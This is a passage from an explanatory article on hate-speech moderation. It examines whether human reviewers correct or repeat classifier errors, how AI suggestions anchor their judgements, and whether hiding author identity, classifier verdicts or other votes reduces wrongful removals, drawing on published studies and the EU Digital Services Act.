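The results would need to show wrongful removals and hateful posts that were cleared, separately for each language and for quotation, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs. That takes a large sample, since telling a 10% error rate from an 8.7% one could require about 8,000 harmless posts in each language. Measuring the hate that no system flags would take a second sample, drawn from all posts. At the rate on Twitter, 100,000 posts would contain only about 290 hateful ones.

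Meta presumably has much of this data, since it says it tests every model against its experienced reviewers. Aswad and colleagues have urged the company to publish its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. The Oversight Board has had early access to the new system and plans to draw on it in a report on how companies should use language models for moderation, but that access was confidential.

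## Whether reviewers correct the classifier's errors or repeat them

Human review spares wrongly labelled users only if reviewers clear the harmless posts that the classifier wrongly flagged. People who want a person to decide every removal expect reviewers to clear most of these posts, while Meta says its models already make fewer mistakes than people do. Reviewers' overall accuracy doesn't show whether they correct the classifier's errors, because someone who is right about nearly every post can still misjudge the same quotations, slurs and group names that the classifier did.

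In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier wrongly flags 9,971 harmless ones. If reviewers uphold 10% of those flags, about 997 wrongful removals remain. If they uphold half, about 4,986 remain. Assuming reviewers recognise 90% of the hateful posts in both cases, 70% of removals would be correct in the first case but only 32% in the second. Yet the reviewers who uphold half the wrong flags could still do very well in an ordinary test, because if they judged every other harmless post correctly, they would be right about 99.5% of all harmless posts.

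How much review helps wrongly labelled users depends on how often reviewers uphold false flags. Suppose a classifier and a reviewer each misjudge 30 posts out of 100. The reviewer corrects about 21 of the classifier's 30 errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but none if they misjudge the same 30 posts.

### Posts that fool both

*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) comes close to measuring this overlap. In the study, 454 crowdworkers acted as moderators and judged the same 30 posts. Ten were easy, and a classifier had misjudged the other 20, half of which were harmless and half toxic. The researchers discarded posts with wrong labels and kept those that at least two of them considered hard but clear-cut.

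One group of participants saw a correct explanation, written by the researchers, beside each post. Even with this help, they misjudged 20% of the harmless posts that the classifier had labelled toxic, compared with 3% of the easy posts. They also misjudged 36% of the toxic posts that the classifier had missed. So they corrected most of the classifier's errors, but were far more likely to misjudge a post if the classifier had misjudged it too.

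If reviewers upheld 20% of the false flags in the million-post example, 1,994 wrongful removals would remain, twice as many as at 10%. A platform's true figure could be lower, since the researchers picked hard posts and used only ten harmless ones. It could also be higher, because working reviewers don't get a correct explanation with every post.

Unaided people may be no more accurate than software. Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, recruited 100 people through a crowdwork site to judge posts from a dataset of mostly veiled hate speech. Those who saw only the text were right 67% of the time, compared with 70% for the classifier. At least four of five senior moderators had agreed on each post, so trained people could evidently do better.

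### Posts about experiencing racism

Someone describing racism they experienced has to mention race and may quote the attacker. Classifiers tend to flag posts with these features, but a human reader should be able to tell a victim from an attacker.

Lee (2023) tested this in the dissertation *Won't you be my neighbor?*, with access to millions of posts from neighbourhood-based social media. Lee compared posts disclosing racial discrimination with posts about bad experiences unrelated to race. Algorithms and people were both more likely to censor the posts about discrimination. Since the other posts were negative too, a general dislike of complaints doesn't explain the gap.

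Lee and colleagues published a fuller version of the research in PNAS in 2024. They ran real posts from one neighbourhood platform through five widely used moderation algorithms, including the latest large language models at the time. The algorithms disproportionately flagged posts describing racism as toxic. Human users tended to make the same mistake, disproportionately flagging these posts for removal.

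The people in the research were ordinary users, who may resent an accusation against their own neighbourhood. A professional reviewer in another country has less at stake and a written rule to apply. The result also concerns a type of post and doesn't show how often people and algorithms flagged the same individual posts. But users' reports help to fill review queues, so the finding matters even if professionals do better. A reviewer who sees that several users have reported a post and that the classifier has flagged it may take this as independent confirmation, when the users and the classifier could both be reacting to the mention of race.

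The harm also extends to people other than the post's author, whom a count of wrongful removals does not include. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who only witnessed this kind of suppression came to view the community, and their place in it, more negatively.

The researchers then reframed the platform's guidelines, which made people across the political spectrum less likely to flag posts recounting racism. This suggests that some people flag these posts because they misunderstand the rule's purpose. Rewriting a guideline also costs far less than retraining a workforce. Professional reviewers read hundreds of posts a day and might slip back into old habits, so a platform would need to repeat the test on them some weeks after the change. It would also need to check that they hadn't started to clear attacks worded as complaints.

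### Reviewers' beliefs and identities

Whether a reviewer repeats a classifier's mistake also depends on who the reviewer is. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked people of varied backgrounds and politics to rate the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, African American English or vulgarity. More conservative annotators, and those who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

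Someone who was only lenient would have given lower ratings to both. These annotators would leave up more attacks on Black people and remove more harmless posts by them, so a platform can't fix the problem by telling reviewers to be stricter or more lenient.

Sap and colleagues also found that the ratings of a popular toxicity detection system reflected only some people's beliefs. Reviewers who share those beliefs will tend to uphold the system's mistakes, which other reviewers are better able to notice. This is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to hire people with different backgrounds and political views.

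In the BIASX experiment, more liberal participants were more accurate than more conservative ones on all three sets of posts. But the researchers wrote the definitions and decided the correct answers, so the difference may partly reflect how much participants shared the researchers' outlook.

A reviewer can treat groups unequally without disliking any of them. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020), a study of moderation on Wikipedia, distinguishes taste-based discrimination, which comes from preferring some groups to others, from statistical discrimination, in which a moderator judges someone by visible signs that are associated with misbehaviour on average. A reviewer who distrusts every new account because abusers often use new accounts is discriminating statistically. More time and context could make this shortcut less necessary, but would probably do little for a reviewer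 who is hostile to a group. An argument for software, also noted in the paper, is that people left to themselves may rely on such signs even more heavily than an algorithm does.

The group under attack can matter as well as the person judging. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, studied this with 135,556 labels that 8,472 crowdworkers had given to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. For each pairing of a kind of annotator with a kind of target, the researchers compared those annotators' labels with everyone else's labels on the same posts. If the annotators gave a stronger label (such as "hate" instead of "maybe") in *a* cases out of *n* and a weaker one in *b* cases, then:

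- bias intensity = (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*)
- bias prevalence = (*a* + *b*) / *n*

If one group's label is stronger in 15 cases out of 100 and weaker in five, the intensity is 0.5 and the prevalence is 0.2. If the label is stronger in three of the 100 cases and weaker in one, the intensity is still 0.5, but the prevalence is only 0.04, so the bias would affect far fewer users. Giorgi and colleagues found biases throughout the data, with marked differences in both measures.

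The researchers also told language models to answer as a person of a particular age, religion or other characteristic. The models' biases differed significantly from those of the people they were imitating, so a platform couldn't assume that a model playing several roles would catch what a varied team of reviewers catches. The models were small ones from 2023 and 2024, and larger current models may imitate people better.

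### When disagreement is a mistake

Both of these bias measures record differences without treating any one group as right. A difference between two reviewers may be one person's error or a real disagreement about the rule.

Under Meta's policy, a reviewer makes a mistake if they overlook the quotation marks in a post that quotes a slur to condemn it, and so remove the post. A reviewer who understands a post comparing an ethnic group to insects but leaves it up on free speech grounds also makes a mistake, because the policy applies whatever the reviewer would prefer.

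Other rules leave reviewers more room to disagree. Deleana Seymour, a consultant in Oakland, told BuzzFeed News that Nextdoor, a neighbourhood platform, suspended her for 48 hours after she called out "racists on Nextdoor". Volunteer moderators had flagged her mocking comment under a rule that conversations must stay "civil and respectful". Labelling the comment hate speech would have been an error under any large platform's definition. It is harder to say whether it was uncivil, and two careful people applying the rule in good faith could disagree.

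People often disagree about whether to remove a post even when it is plainly hateful. In an experiment reported in *Illusory interparty disagreement* (2024), Americans decided whether to remove hateful posts. They removed 60.4% of those targeting Black people, 58.6% of those targeting Jews, 54.8% of those targeting Palestinians and 54.6% of those targeting white people. At a removal rate of 60.4%, two people picked at random would disagree about the same post up to 48% of the time.

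Party affiliation explains little of this disagreement. Republicans and Democrats both prioritized removing hate speech against Black people and Jews over hate speech against white people, though Democrats were slightly more inclined to deactivate the accounts responsible. Balancing review teams by party would still leave reviewers who disagreed about whether to remove hate speech at all. However, the participants were giving their own preferences, while reviewers are paid to apply a rule they may not like.

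Better reviewers can reduce mistakes, but they can't settle a disagreement over what the rule should be. Taking a vote only makes the majority's reading the rule. To distinguish mistakes from disagreements about the rule, a platform could ask reviewers who disagree to write down what they think the post's author meant and which part of the policy applies. If they differ about the meaning, one of them has probably missed something, and more context might help. If they agree about the meaning but differ about the policy, the people who write the policy need to decide. Until they do, the platform shouldn't count either decision as a reviewer's error.

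### Giving reviewers an explanation

A platform can also try to improve reviewers' decisions by explaining why a post might break the rules. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves et al., 2024) tested this on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat, all with experience of abusive language. Each judged 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with a general statement of the rule, and 800 with tags on the relevant words. For the post "immigrants are parasites", the general statement would describe a ban on dehumanising comparisons, while the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as the comparison.

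The table sets their results beside those of the two crowdworker experiments. All changes are relative to seeing the post alone.

| Study | What people saw | Accuracy | Time per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calabrese and colleagues | General statement of the rule | No significant change | No significant change |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Tags for target and type of attack | No significant change | 1.3 seconds faster |
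| Zhang and colleagues | Researchers' written explanation | Up 7.7 points on hard harmless posts, 7.2 on hard toxic ones | 4 to 5 seconds slower |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Highlighted words showing intent | Up from 67% to 79% | 6 seconds slower |
| Carvallo and colleagues | Highlighted group names | Up from 67% to 68% | 7 seconds slower |

The Snapchat moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, so the tags saved 7.4% of their time. Most of them ignored the general statements or looked at them only when in doubt, presumably because they already knew the rules. With tags, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster and 12% slower. Everyone who slowed down had seen the tagged posts first, so they may just have been getting used to unfamiliar material.

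The moderators' accuracy on harmless posts, which made up a tenth of the total, did not change significantly with the tags. They were no more likely to condemn a harmless post when tags suggested a violation, but the tags did not help wrongly flagged users either. Together the moderators made about 2,000 judgements of harmless posts under each condition, so a large effect would probably have shown up.

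Conditions on a real platform might be less favourable. In the study, human annotators wrote the tags, which were correct for 80% of posts, whereas the best model at the time for producing them had an F1 score of about 53%. The study also had a low share of harmless posts. In the million-post example, almost 80% of flagged posts are harmless, so tags that point to an offence in every flagged post would mislead reviewers far more often.

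Tags of this kind are also limited for hate speech because they show only the evidence against a post. In the tweet that asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans", they would mark the nationality and the insult but not "was it the political scientist saying", the words that show the author was asking about someone else's remark.

In BIASX, the explanation for a toxic post named the group it targeted and the stereotype it implied, while the explanation for a harmless post gave a reason for leaving it up. For instance, a post containing profanity about constant rain could carry the note "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate". This may be why the explanations helped with harmless posts, although the researchers considered that result less certain than the one for toxic posts.

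Explanations written by GPT-3.5 helped less than the researchers' own. On the hard toxic posts, only 60% of GPT-3.5's explanations were correct, and participants who read them were right 56% of the time, compared with 64% for those who read the researchers' explanations. In one case the model described a veiled attack as harmless, and the share of participants who judged the post correctly fell from 55% to 40%. Current models would make fewer such errors. Explanations also increased the time participants took per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, so a platform might show them only for difficult posts.

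Telling people which group a post mentions seems to help them very little. BIASX participants who saw only the group's name took about four seconds longer, were no more accurate, and were more likely to find the task mentally demanding. In Carvallo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting group names raised accuracy by one point. When a classifier flags a harmless post, it is often because the post mentions a group, so pointing out the mention gives the reviewer no new reason to doubt the flag.

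Highlighting intent worked much better. The software marked words that expressed, for example, a threat or a derogatory remark, and people who saw these marks were right 79% of the time. People who saw random highlights were right 66% of the time, so the benefit came from the content of the marks rather than the mere presence of highlights. But marking a phrase as derogatory comes close to telling people that the post is hateful, and some participants may simply have followed the marks. The published accuracy also combines harmless and hateful posts, so we can't tell how many innocent users the marks would have helped.

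The same tags also improve classifiers. On the dataset the posts came from, a classifier trained on text with intent tags had an F1 score of 79.1%, compared with 72.9% for the same type of classifier trained without them. Showing that an explanation helps reviewers therefore isn't enough to justify having reviewers, because a platform could give the same information to the classifier.

### Routine approval

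Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to notice and overrule an algorithm's errors, as oversight policies require. In his view, requiring oversight can make matters worse by making a faulty system look respectable. An agency can answer critics by pointing to the person overseeing the system, and that person may take the blame for errors they had little chance of catching.

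The argument also applies to content moderation. A reviewer with a long queue may be drawn towards the classifier's verdict and can easily start approving flags routinely. The user is then told that a person has looked at the post, which makes the decision seem better founded than it was. Software can also repeat a reviewer's mistake on other posts, as Meta's did when it removed copies of the cartoon about police violence in Colombia because of one reviewer's error.

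The experiments give Green's objection only partial support. The Snapchat moderators were no more likely to condemn harmless posts when they saw tags suggesting an offence, and BIASX participants cleared about 80% of the harmless posts that a classifier had wrongly labelled harmful. But participants in an experiment know that researchers are checking their answers, and they don't have to stay attentive for months.

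One remedy, which Tonneau and colleagues recommend, is to have several people judge each post. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers' mistakes are spread across posts or concentrated on a few confusing ones. The next table shows how many of 1,000 harmless posts flagged by a classifier would be wrongly removed if reviewers voted without influencing each other. The reviewers' average error rate is 10% in both rows.

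| | One reviewer | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Every post misleads 10% of reviewers | 100 | 28 |
| 900 posts mislead 5%, and 100 posts mislead 55% | 100 | 64 |

If mistakes are concentrated in a group of confusing posts, two extra reviewers prevent only about half as many wrongful removals as they would if mistakes were evenly spread. Within that group, they slightly increase wrongful removals, from 55 to 57. A majority is more reliable than one person only on posts that most reviewers judge correctly. If most reviewers mistake a reclaimed slur for an attack, adding more reviewers like them makes a wrong decision more likely.

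A platform could instead remove a post only if all three reviewers agree. This would reduce the wrongful removals in the second row to about 17. But if each reviewer recognises 90% of hateful posts, it would also leave up 27% of the hateful posts the classifier had flagged.

Training can reduce the mistakes reviewers make because they don't know the rules or the local slang. It can also bring their judgements closer together, as the HateDay annotators' practice rounds showed. But agreement is only useful if the shared judgement is right, so the practice posts need to include quotations, reclaimed slurs and accounts of racism, with carefully checked answers.

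Training may also have to counter the effects of the work itself. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, ran an experiment with 199 employees of a global moderation company. Seeing false claims at work increased the employees' later belief in them by 7.1%, and encouraging people to think about accuracy offered some protection. Reviewers who read hateful stereotypes all day might be affected similarly, but the experiment didn't test this.

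There is better evidence for clearer rules, since the reworded guidelines made people less likely to silence accounts of racism. The evidence on review time is more mixed. BIASX participants who saw a full explanation took longer and did better, but those who saw only the group's name took almost as long and did no better. Extra time seems to help only if the reviewer has something useful to consider. At Snapchat, moderators' average time per post without explanations ranged from under seven seconds to 45 seconds, so a single time limit would affect them very differently.

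Green proposes that an organisation show that people can provide human oversight before it relies on them to do so. A platform could test this by taking posts that its classifier has wrongly flagged, having experts confirm that they are harmless, and adding them to reviewers' ordinary queues. Among 50 such posts, a reviewer with a 10% error rate would uphold about five flags, and one with a 50% error rate would uphold about 25. The test posts would have to look like any others in the queue, because reviewers would take more care with posts they recognised as tests.

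## What reviewers should be shown

A reviewer's screen may show the author's profile and past strikes, the classifier's score and other reviewers' votes beside each post. Blinding means hiding some of this so that it can't sway the decision. It also removes facts that a careful reviewer could use, so the case for it depends on what the platform hides.

| What the platform hides | Error this should prevent | What the reviewer loses |
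|---|---|---|
| The author's identity | Judging people by their group, or by signs such as a new account | Whether someone using a slur belongs to the group it targets |
| The classifier's verdict | Anchoring, in which a suggestion seen beforehand pulls a person's judgement towards it | Evidence that the classifier picked up and the reviewer missed |
| Other reviewers' votes | Copying a colleague's mistake | A colleague's knowledge of slang or local events |

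### The author's identity

Reviewers can discriminate by race even when they aren't told an author's race, because people's writing often reveals their background. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless equivalent in African American English, a score of 95%.

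The researchers traced this kind of error to human labels. They used software to estimate, from the words in each tweet, how likely it was to be in African American English, and applied it to two widely used collections of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and one of about 100,000. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). The correlation with the hate speech label was much weaker, at −0.06 in the smaller collection and 0.14 in the larger.

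Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English more typical of white users. On a separate set of tweets whose authors had reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. The researchers assumed that neither group's tweets were more offensive on average, so some of that difference could be real. A platform that bans only hate speech should in principle be less affected, but classifiers and people often confuse offensive posts with hateful ones.

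Sap and colleagues then tested whether information about the author changes people's labels. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets in three versions of the task, with five ratings per tweet in each. The first version showed only the tweet, the second added its likely dialect, and the third instead added the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often people answered "yes" for tweets in African American English.

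| What people saw | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the tweet-only group were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether people were offended themselves.

This counts against simple blinding, because the people who saw only the tweet were the blinded group, and they labelled tweets offensive most often. Hiding the author's name and photo leaves the dialect in the text. A reviewer can still react to unfamiliar wording, without any sign that it might be ordinary speech for the writer.

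The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the author's race. The instructions for both informed groups also explained that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, and gave examples. That explanation might have worked just as well without a guess about each author. About three quarters of the participants were white, and some participants may also have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers measured how many tweets people called offensive but didn't check whether the informed groups had become too lenient towards real abuse.

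Reclaimed slurs are a stronger reason to show reviewers something about a post's author. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues had six transgender and non-binary annotators judge short posts containing LGBTQ slurs. The researchers adapted the posts from tweets by non-binary users, choosing ones where the slur's use seemed harmless. Annotators labelled 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and 82.4% when they assumed the author did not.

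Much of this gap comes from the definition of harm the annotators were given, since most of its criteria applied only to authors from outside the group. But Meta's rule on slurs also depends on whether the author belongs to the targeted group. A reviewer who applies such a rule without seeing the author has to guess, and a wrong guess either silences a member of the group or leaves an attack online. The author's identity matters less when someone quotes a slur or objects to it. Annotators were less likely to find those posts harmful even when they assumed an outsider had written them.

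Platforms rarely know an author's race or sexuality, and guessing brings back the surveillance problem that Chance and colleagues raised. Dialect is a poor guide to race, because many African Americans don't use African American English in every context and some people of other races use it too. A platform could avoid guessing by giving every reviewer notes on dialects and reclaimed words, and by showing only the personal details that authors have chosen to share. Written guidance may work, since reworded guidelines have made people less likely to flag accounts of racism.

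### When moderators judge by the account

One reason to hide the author's identity is that reviewers may treat some accounts as suspicious whatever they post. The best field evidence comes from Wikipedia, where volunteers undo edits that damage articles. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* examined 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. Moderators could see whether an editor had a registered account and, if so, whether they had created a profile page (called a user page). A classifier scored each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be damaging, and the site flagged edits that scored above set thresholds.

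The researchers used a regression discontinuity design, comparing edits that scored within 0.03 of a threshold on either side. According to the classifier, edits on the two sides are almost equally likely to be damaging, but only those on one side are flagged, so a sudden jump at the threshold in how often moderators undo edits is probably an effect of the flag. The table gives the estimated share of edits undone within 48 hours.

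| Flag | Editors | Just below the threshold | Just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | Unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Registered | 4.6% | 14.3% |
| "Likely damaging" | Unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% |
| "Likely damaging" | Registered | 15.5% | 44.5% |
| "Maybe damaging" | Without a user page | 5.6% | 18.1% |
| "Maybe damaging" | With a user page | 4.0% | 7.4% |

Just below these thresholds, moderators undid unregistered users' edits two to three times as often as registered users' edits with nearly the same score. The unregistered users' edits were probably no worse, because the classifier was biased towards rating their edits as more damaging than they were. Flags narrowed the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 4.9 at the lower threshold, and from 18 to 5.7 at the higher one, mainly by drawing attention to bad edits from registered users.

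Moderators' decisions about unregistered users may also have become slightly more accurate. When an edit had the "likely damaging" flag, the share of moderators' reversals that a third editor then overturned fell from 3.1% to 2.8%.

User pages showed the opposite pattern. The gap between editors with and without one grew from 1.6 points to 10.7 at the "maybe damaging" threshold. The researchers therefore call the relationship between flags and fairness "complex and contingent". They suggest that a flag can replace one sign moderators rely on while reinforcing another, and that moderators may never have been especially suspicious of people without user pages. Bias in the classifier could also contribute.

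Moderators could see the editor's status in every case and only the flag varied, so the study doesn't test blinding. The researchers say they can't establish what effect the visible signs had. Vandalism is also easier to recognise than hate speech. Still, the results make it plausible that a hate-speech reviewer would treat a new or anonymous account more harshly than an established one for the same words.

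Wikipedia did use blinding at an earlier stage. The volunteers who labelled the classifier's training data couldn't see who had made each edit, yet the classifier was still biased against unregistered editors. This may be because the training data also included edits by established editors, which the developers assumed were harmless. Blinding the people who label data can't correct a bias that enters the data another way.

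A platform can show reviewers some facts about an author and withhold others. If a rule lets group members use a slur and a woman's post uses a slur for lesbians, a mention of her girlfriend in her profile may be relevant, but the account's age and follower count are not. Past strikes are especially risky to show because the classifier may have caused them. Someone who often quotes abuse to condemn it would look like a repeat offender, and reviewers would be more likely to believe the next false flag.

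### The classifier's verdict

On Wikipedia, the "maybe damaging" flag raised the chance that moderators would undo an edit from under 6% to about 17% across all editors. Part of this increase arose because moderators look for flagged edits and may never see the others. Anchoring is a separate problem, in which reviewers who would have read a post anyway judge it differently after seeing the automated verdict.

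*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how AI-suggested labels affect annotators' work, using 410 crowdworkers who made more than 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, they marked the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4. These labels were either already highlighted as answers or listed under the excerpt, with or without a note that they came from AI. Five people labelled each excerpt.

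| | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's F1 score, with people's majority labels as the correct answers | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't save time, although people who saw them also had to answer an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. These people felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed about as many comprehension checks as people who saw no suggestions.

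GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, and its F1 score rose only because the people whose answers counted as correct had seen those labels. Any platform that measures its classifier against reviewers' decisions could be misled in the same way. In the earlier example of a million posts, only 21% of the classifier's flags were correct. If reviewers could see the classifier's verdicts and upheld half of the wrong flags, the platform would report a precision of about 60%. Retraining the classifier on their decisions would then reinforce many of its mistakes.

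However, the task was very different from hate-speech review. The crowdworkers had to choose from a long list of themes, and an excerpt could have several or none, so a suggestion could remind them of a label they would have overlooked. A hate-speech reviewer, by contrast, usually decides whether a post breaks one rule. The crowdworkers also had no special training, and nobody lost a post because of their answers.

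Evidence from work closer to hate speech is less alarming. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a project in which annotators labelled hate speech with hints from a model. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 when they labelled 500 new items without them. If the hints had strongly drawn everyone to the same answer, agreement should have been noticeably higher with them. But the comparison doesn't show which labels people chose, and annotators who had already worked with the hints might have learned to label as the model does. The Snapchat moderators discussed earlier were also no more likely to condemn harmless posts when they saw tags that suggested an offence.

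Professional experience may make people less likely to rely too heavily on automated advice. Among the studies covered by *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found such over-reliance, and the four that did not all tested experts on work resembling their own. But reviewers are also under time pressure, so the effort needed to correct a mistake matters. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. Wrong flags are therefore more likely to stand if a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but has to fill in a form to clear the post.

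### When a suggestion helps

Hiding the verdict also has a drawback, because a good suggestion can counteract a person's own bias. *Power Echoes* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied this using disputes between customers and businesses on Dianping, a Chinese review site. Fifty people each judged 70 disputes, half of them with suggestions they believed came from AI. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, using the site's crowd verdicts and the best reasons its users had given.

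The researchers tested what swayed people by adding a detail to one side's statement, such as a claim to be following the platform's rules or an offer of compensation. Among people who saw no suggestions, five kinds of detail shifted support towards the business, often even when the detail was in the customer's statement. Suggestions weakened four of these biases. For example, when a statement contained a threat, support for the customer was 12 percentage points higher among people who saw suggestions. Some participants said in interviews that the suggestions had directed them back to the facts in dispute.

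But AI suggestions strengthened the bias caused by appeals to the rules, and introduced a new one. People became more likely to side with the business when a statement included a link to an outside source, even though the link was empty. One participant assumed the AI had verified it. In hate-speech review, a classifier's approval could similarly make a reviewer stop checking a claim, such as whether a quotation is genuine.

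The suggestions in this study were better than a platform could expect, because the researchers had selected them for quality. A hate-speech classifier that flags four harmless posts for every hateful one would give much worse suggestions. People judging a dispute can also compare two sides, while a reviewer usually has only the post.

Which information the software shows reviewers may matter as much as whether it shows any. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) had 232 people judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw how an earlier group of annotators had labelled each conversation. With that label alone, participants agreed with the majority of all annotators 49.8% of the time. Adding a model's verdict left this almost unchanged, at 48.2%. Pointing out features of the conversation that the earlier group tended to overlook raised it to 60.9%.

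With this method, a reviewer checking a wrongly flagged post would be told that it contains a quotation and a sentence objecting to it, instead of being given a score of 0.95. A classifier is likely to have missed that kind of evidence. The experiment supports the method only modestly, because participants were still wrong about four times in ten and all of them had already seen someone else's label.

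### Other reviewers' votes

Having three people judge a post helps because they are unlikely all to make the same mistake. If each one is wrong with probability e, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong when exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3e²(1 − e) + e³

With e at 10%, this is 0.027 + 0.001, or 2.8%, which gives the 28 wrongful removals per 1,000 harmless posts mentioned earlier.

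The calculation fails if reviewers can see each other's votes. Suppose the second and third reviewers sometimes copy the first one's vote without thinking, and otherwise judge the post themselves with the same 10% error rate.

| Chance that each later reviewer copies the first | Wrongful removals per 1,000 harmless posts | Posts on which all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28 | 73% |
| 25% | 60 | 78% |
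| 50% | 82 | 84% |
| 100% | 100 | 100% |

If later reviewers copy earlier decisions half the time, they provide only a quarter of the benefit they otherwise would. Copying also makes reviewers agree more often, so a platform that judged its review teams by their rate of agreement would think they were improving.

A platform that pays for extra reviewers should hide the classifier's verdict from them, as well as each other's votes. Suppose a single reviewer who hasn't seen the verdict would wrongly remove 100 of 1,000 harmless posts that the classifier flagged. Now suppose three reviewers work separately but see the verdict, and each has a 25% chance of simply accepting a false flag. Each would be wrong about 32.5% of the time, and the majority would remove 248 of the posts. Annotators may also have accepted the machine's suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, where all five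 were several times as likely to agree on a label if GPT-4 had suggested it.

Hiding votes also doesn't help when reviewers share a bias, such as the racial attitudes that Sap and colleagues linked to toxicity ratings in their later study. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that majority labels in training data can override a minority community's own view of what is hateful and what is merely offensive. Three methods of correcting the classifier afterwards failed to restore its accuracy on disputed posts, and the paper concludes that the annotators need to include members of that community.

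Reviewers who can't consult each other miss out on what the others know. One of them might know, for example, that a word is a local nickname. They can still share this after everyone has voted, if the platform asks a divided group to explain their reasons and vote again. The platform should keep the original votes, because only those were cast without influence from the other reviewers.

### An order for showing information

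A platform could delay most of this information instead of hiding it permanently. None of the studies above tested the sequence proposed below as a whole.

The reviewer would first read the post and the conversation around it, without seeing the author's profile, the classifier's score or any votes. The exact words should be visible, because participants in *HateBuffer* (2025) rated hateful comments as less severe when software had hidden or reworded parts of them to protect moderators. The reviewer would record what the post seems to mean, whether it appears to break the rule, and whether any missing fact could change the answer.

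The platform would then reveal context that matters under the rule, such as the author's self-description or a note on the dialect. For example, a post might invite "all my" friends to a party and call them by a slur for lesbians. The reviewer might first write that the tone is friendly but that the decision depends on who the author is. A profile in which the author says she is a lesbian would settle it. If the post instead compared lesbians to vermin, the reviewer would not need to see the profile.

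Reviewers would decide before seeing the classifier's verdict, which would preferably come with the evidence behind it. They could then change their decision, but would have to name something in the post that justified the change. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation.

Reviewers who are asked for a judgement early on may become attached to their first answer. In the dialect experiment, people saw the extra information before they rated the tweet, and it might have changed fewer minds if they had seen it afterwards. This is a reason to let reviewers answer "depends on the author" in the first step instead of making them choose between removal and approval.

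The classifier's verdict is also hard to hide completely. If a queue contains only flagged posts, reviewers know the verdict on each one. To prevent this, the platform would have to mix in unflagged posts, which would mean more reviews but would also help reveal hate that the classifier misses.

No field trial of blinded hate-speech review seems to have been published, although platforms may have run their own. A trial could randomly assign flagged posts to reviewers who see everything at once or to reviewers who follow the sequence. Experts would separately decide the correct answers. The platform would record each reviewer's answer at every step, so it could count how often reviewers changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the profile or the verdict, and how often they did the reverse.

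## Whether explanations, appeals and published data reduce errors

However a platform arranges its reviews, some users will lose posts that broke no rule. The platform can tell them why it removed a post, let them appeal to a person, and publish its error rates. A user who learns that the platform objected to a slur can reply that the slur was in a quotation. A successful appeal restores one post, but it prevents later mistakes only if the platform also fixes whatever caused the removal. Published error rates let outsiders see where a platform goes wrong and press it to improve, but they don't restore posts by themselves.

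Most of the evidence comes from the European Union, because its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to do all of this.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

If Facebook removes a German user's post that quotes a slur to condemn it, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the company to send the user a statement of reasons. According to *Trading nuance for scale* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025), the statement must cover what the platform did, the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether software found the post or decided what to do with it, and how the user can object. Platforms must also send each statement, without personal details, to a public database that the European Commission runs.

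Article 20 lets users complain to Facebook for free, including people who reported a post that the platform left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on a complaint, and Facebook can't make it solely by automated means. In the Al-Shifa case, Meta's software rejected an appeal without human review, which this rule is meant to prevent.

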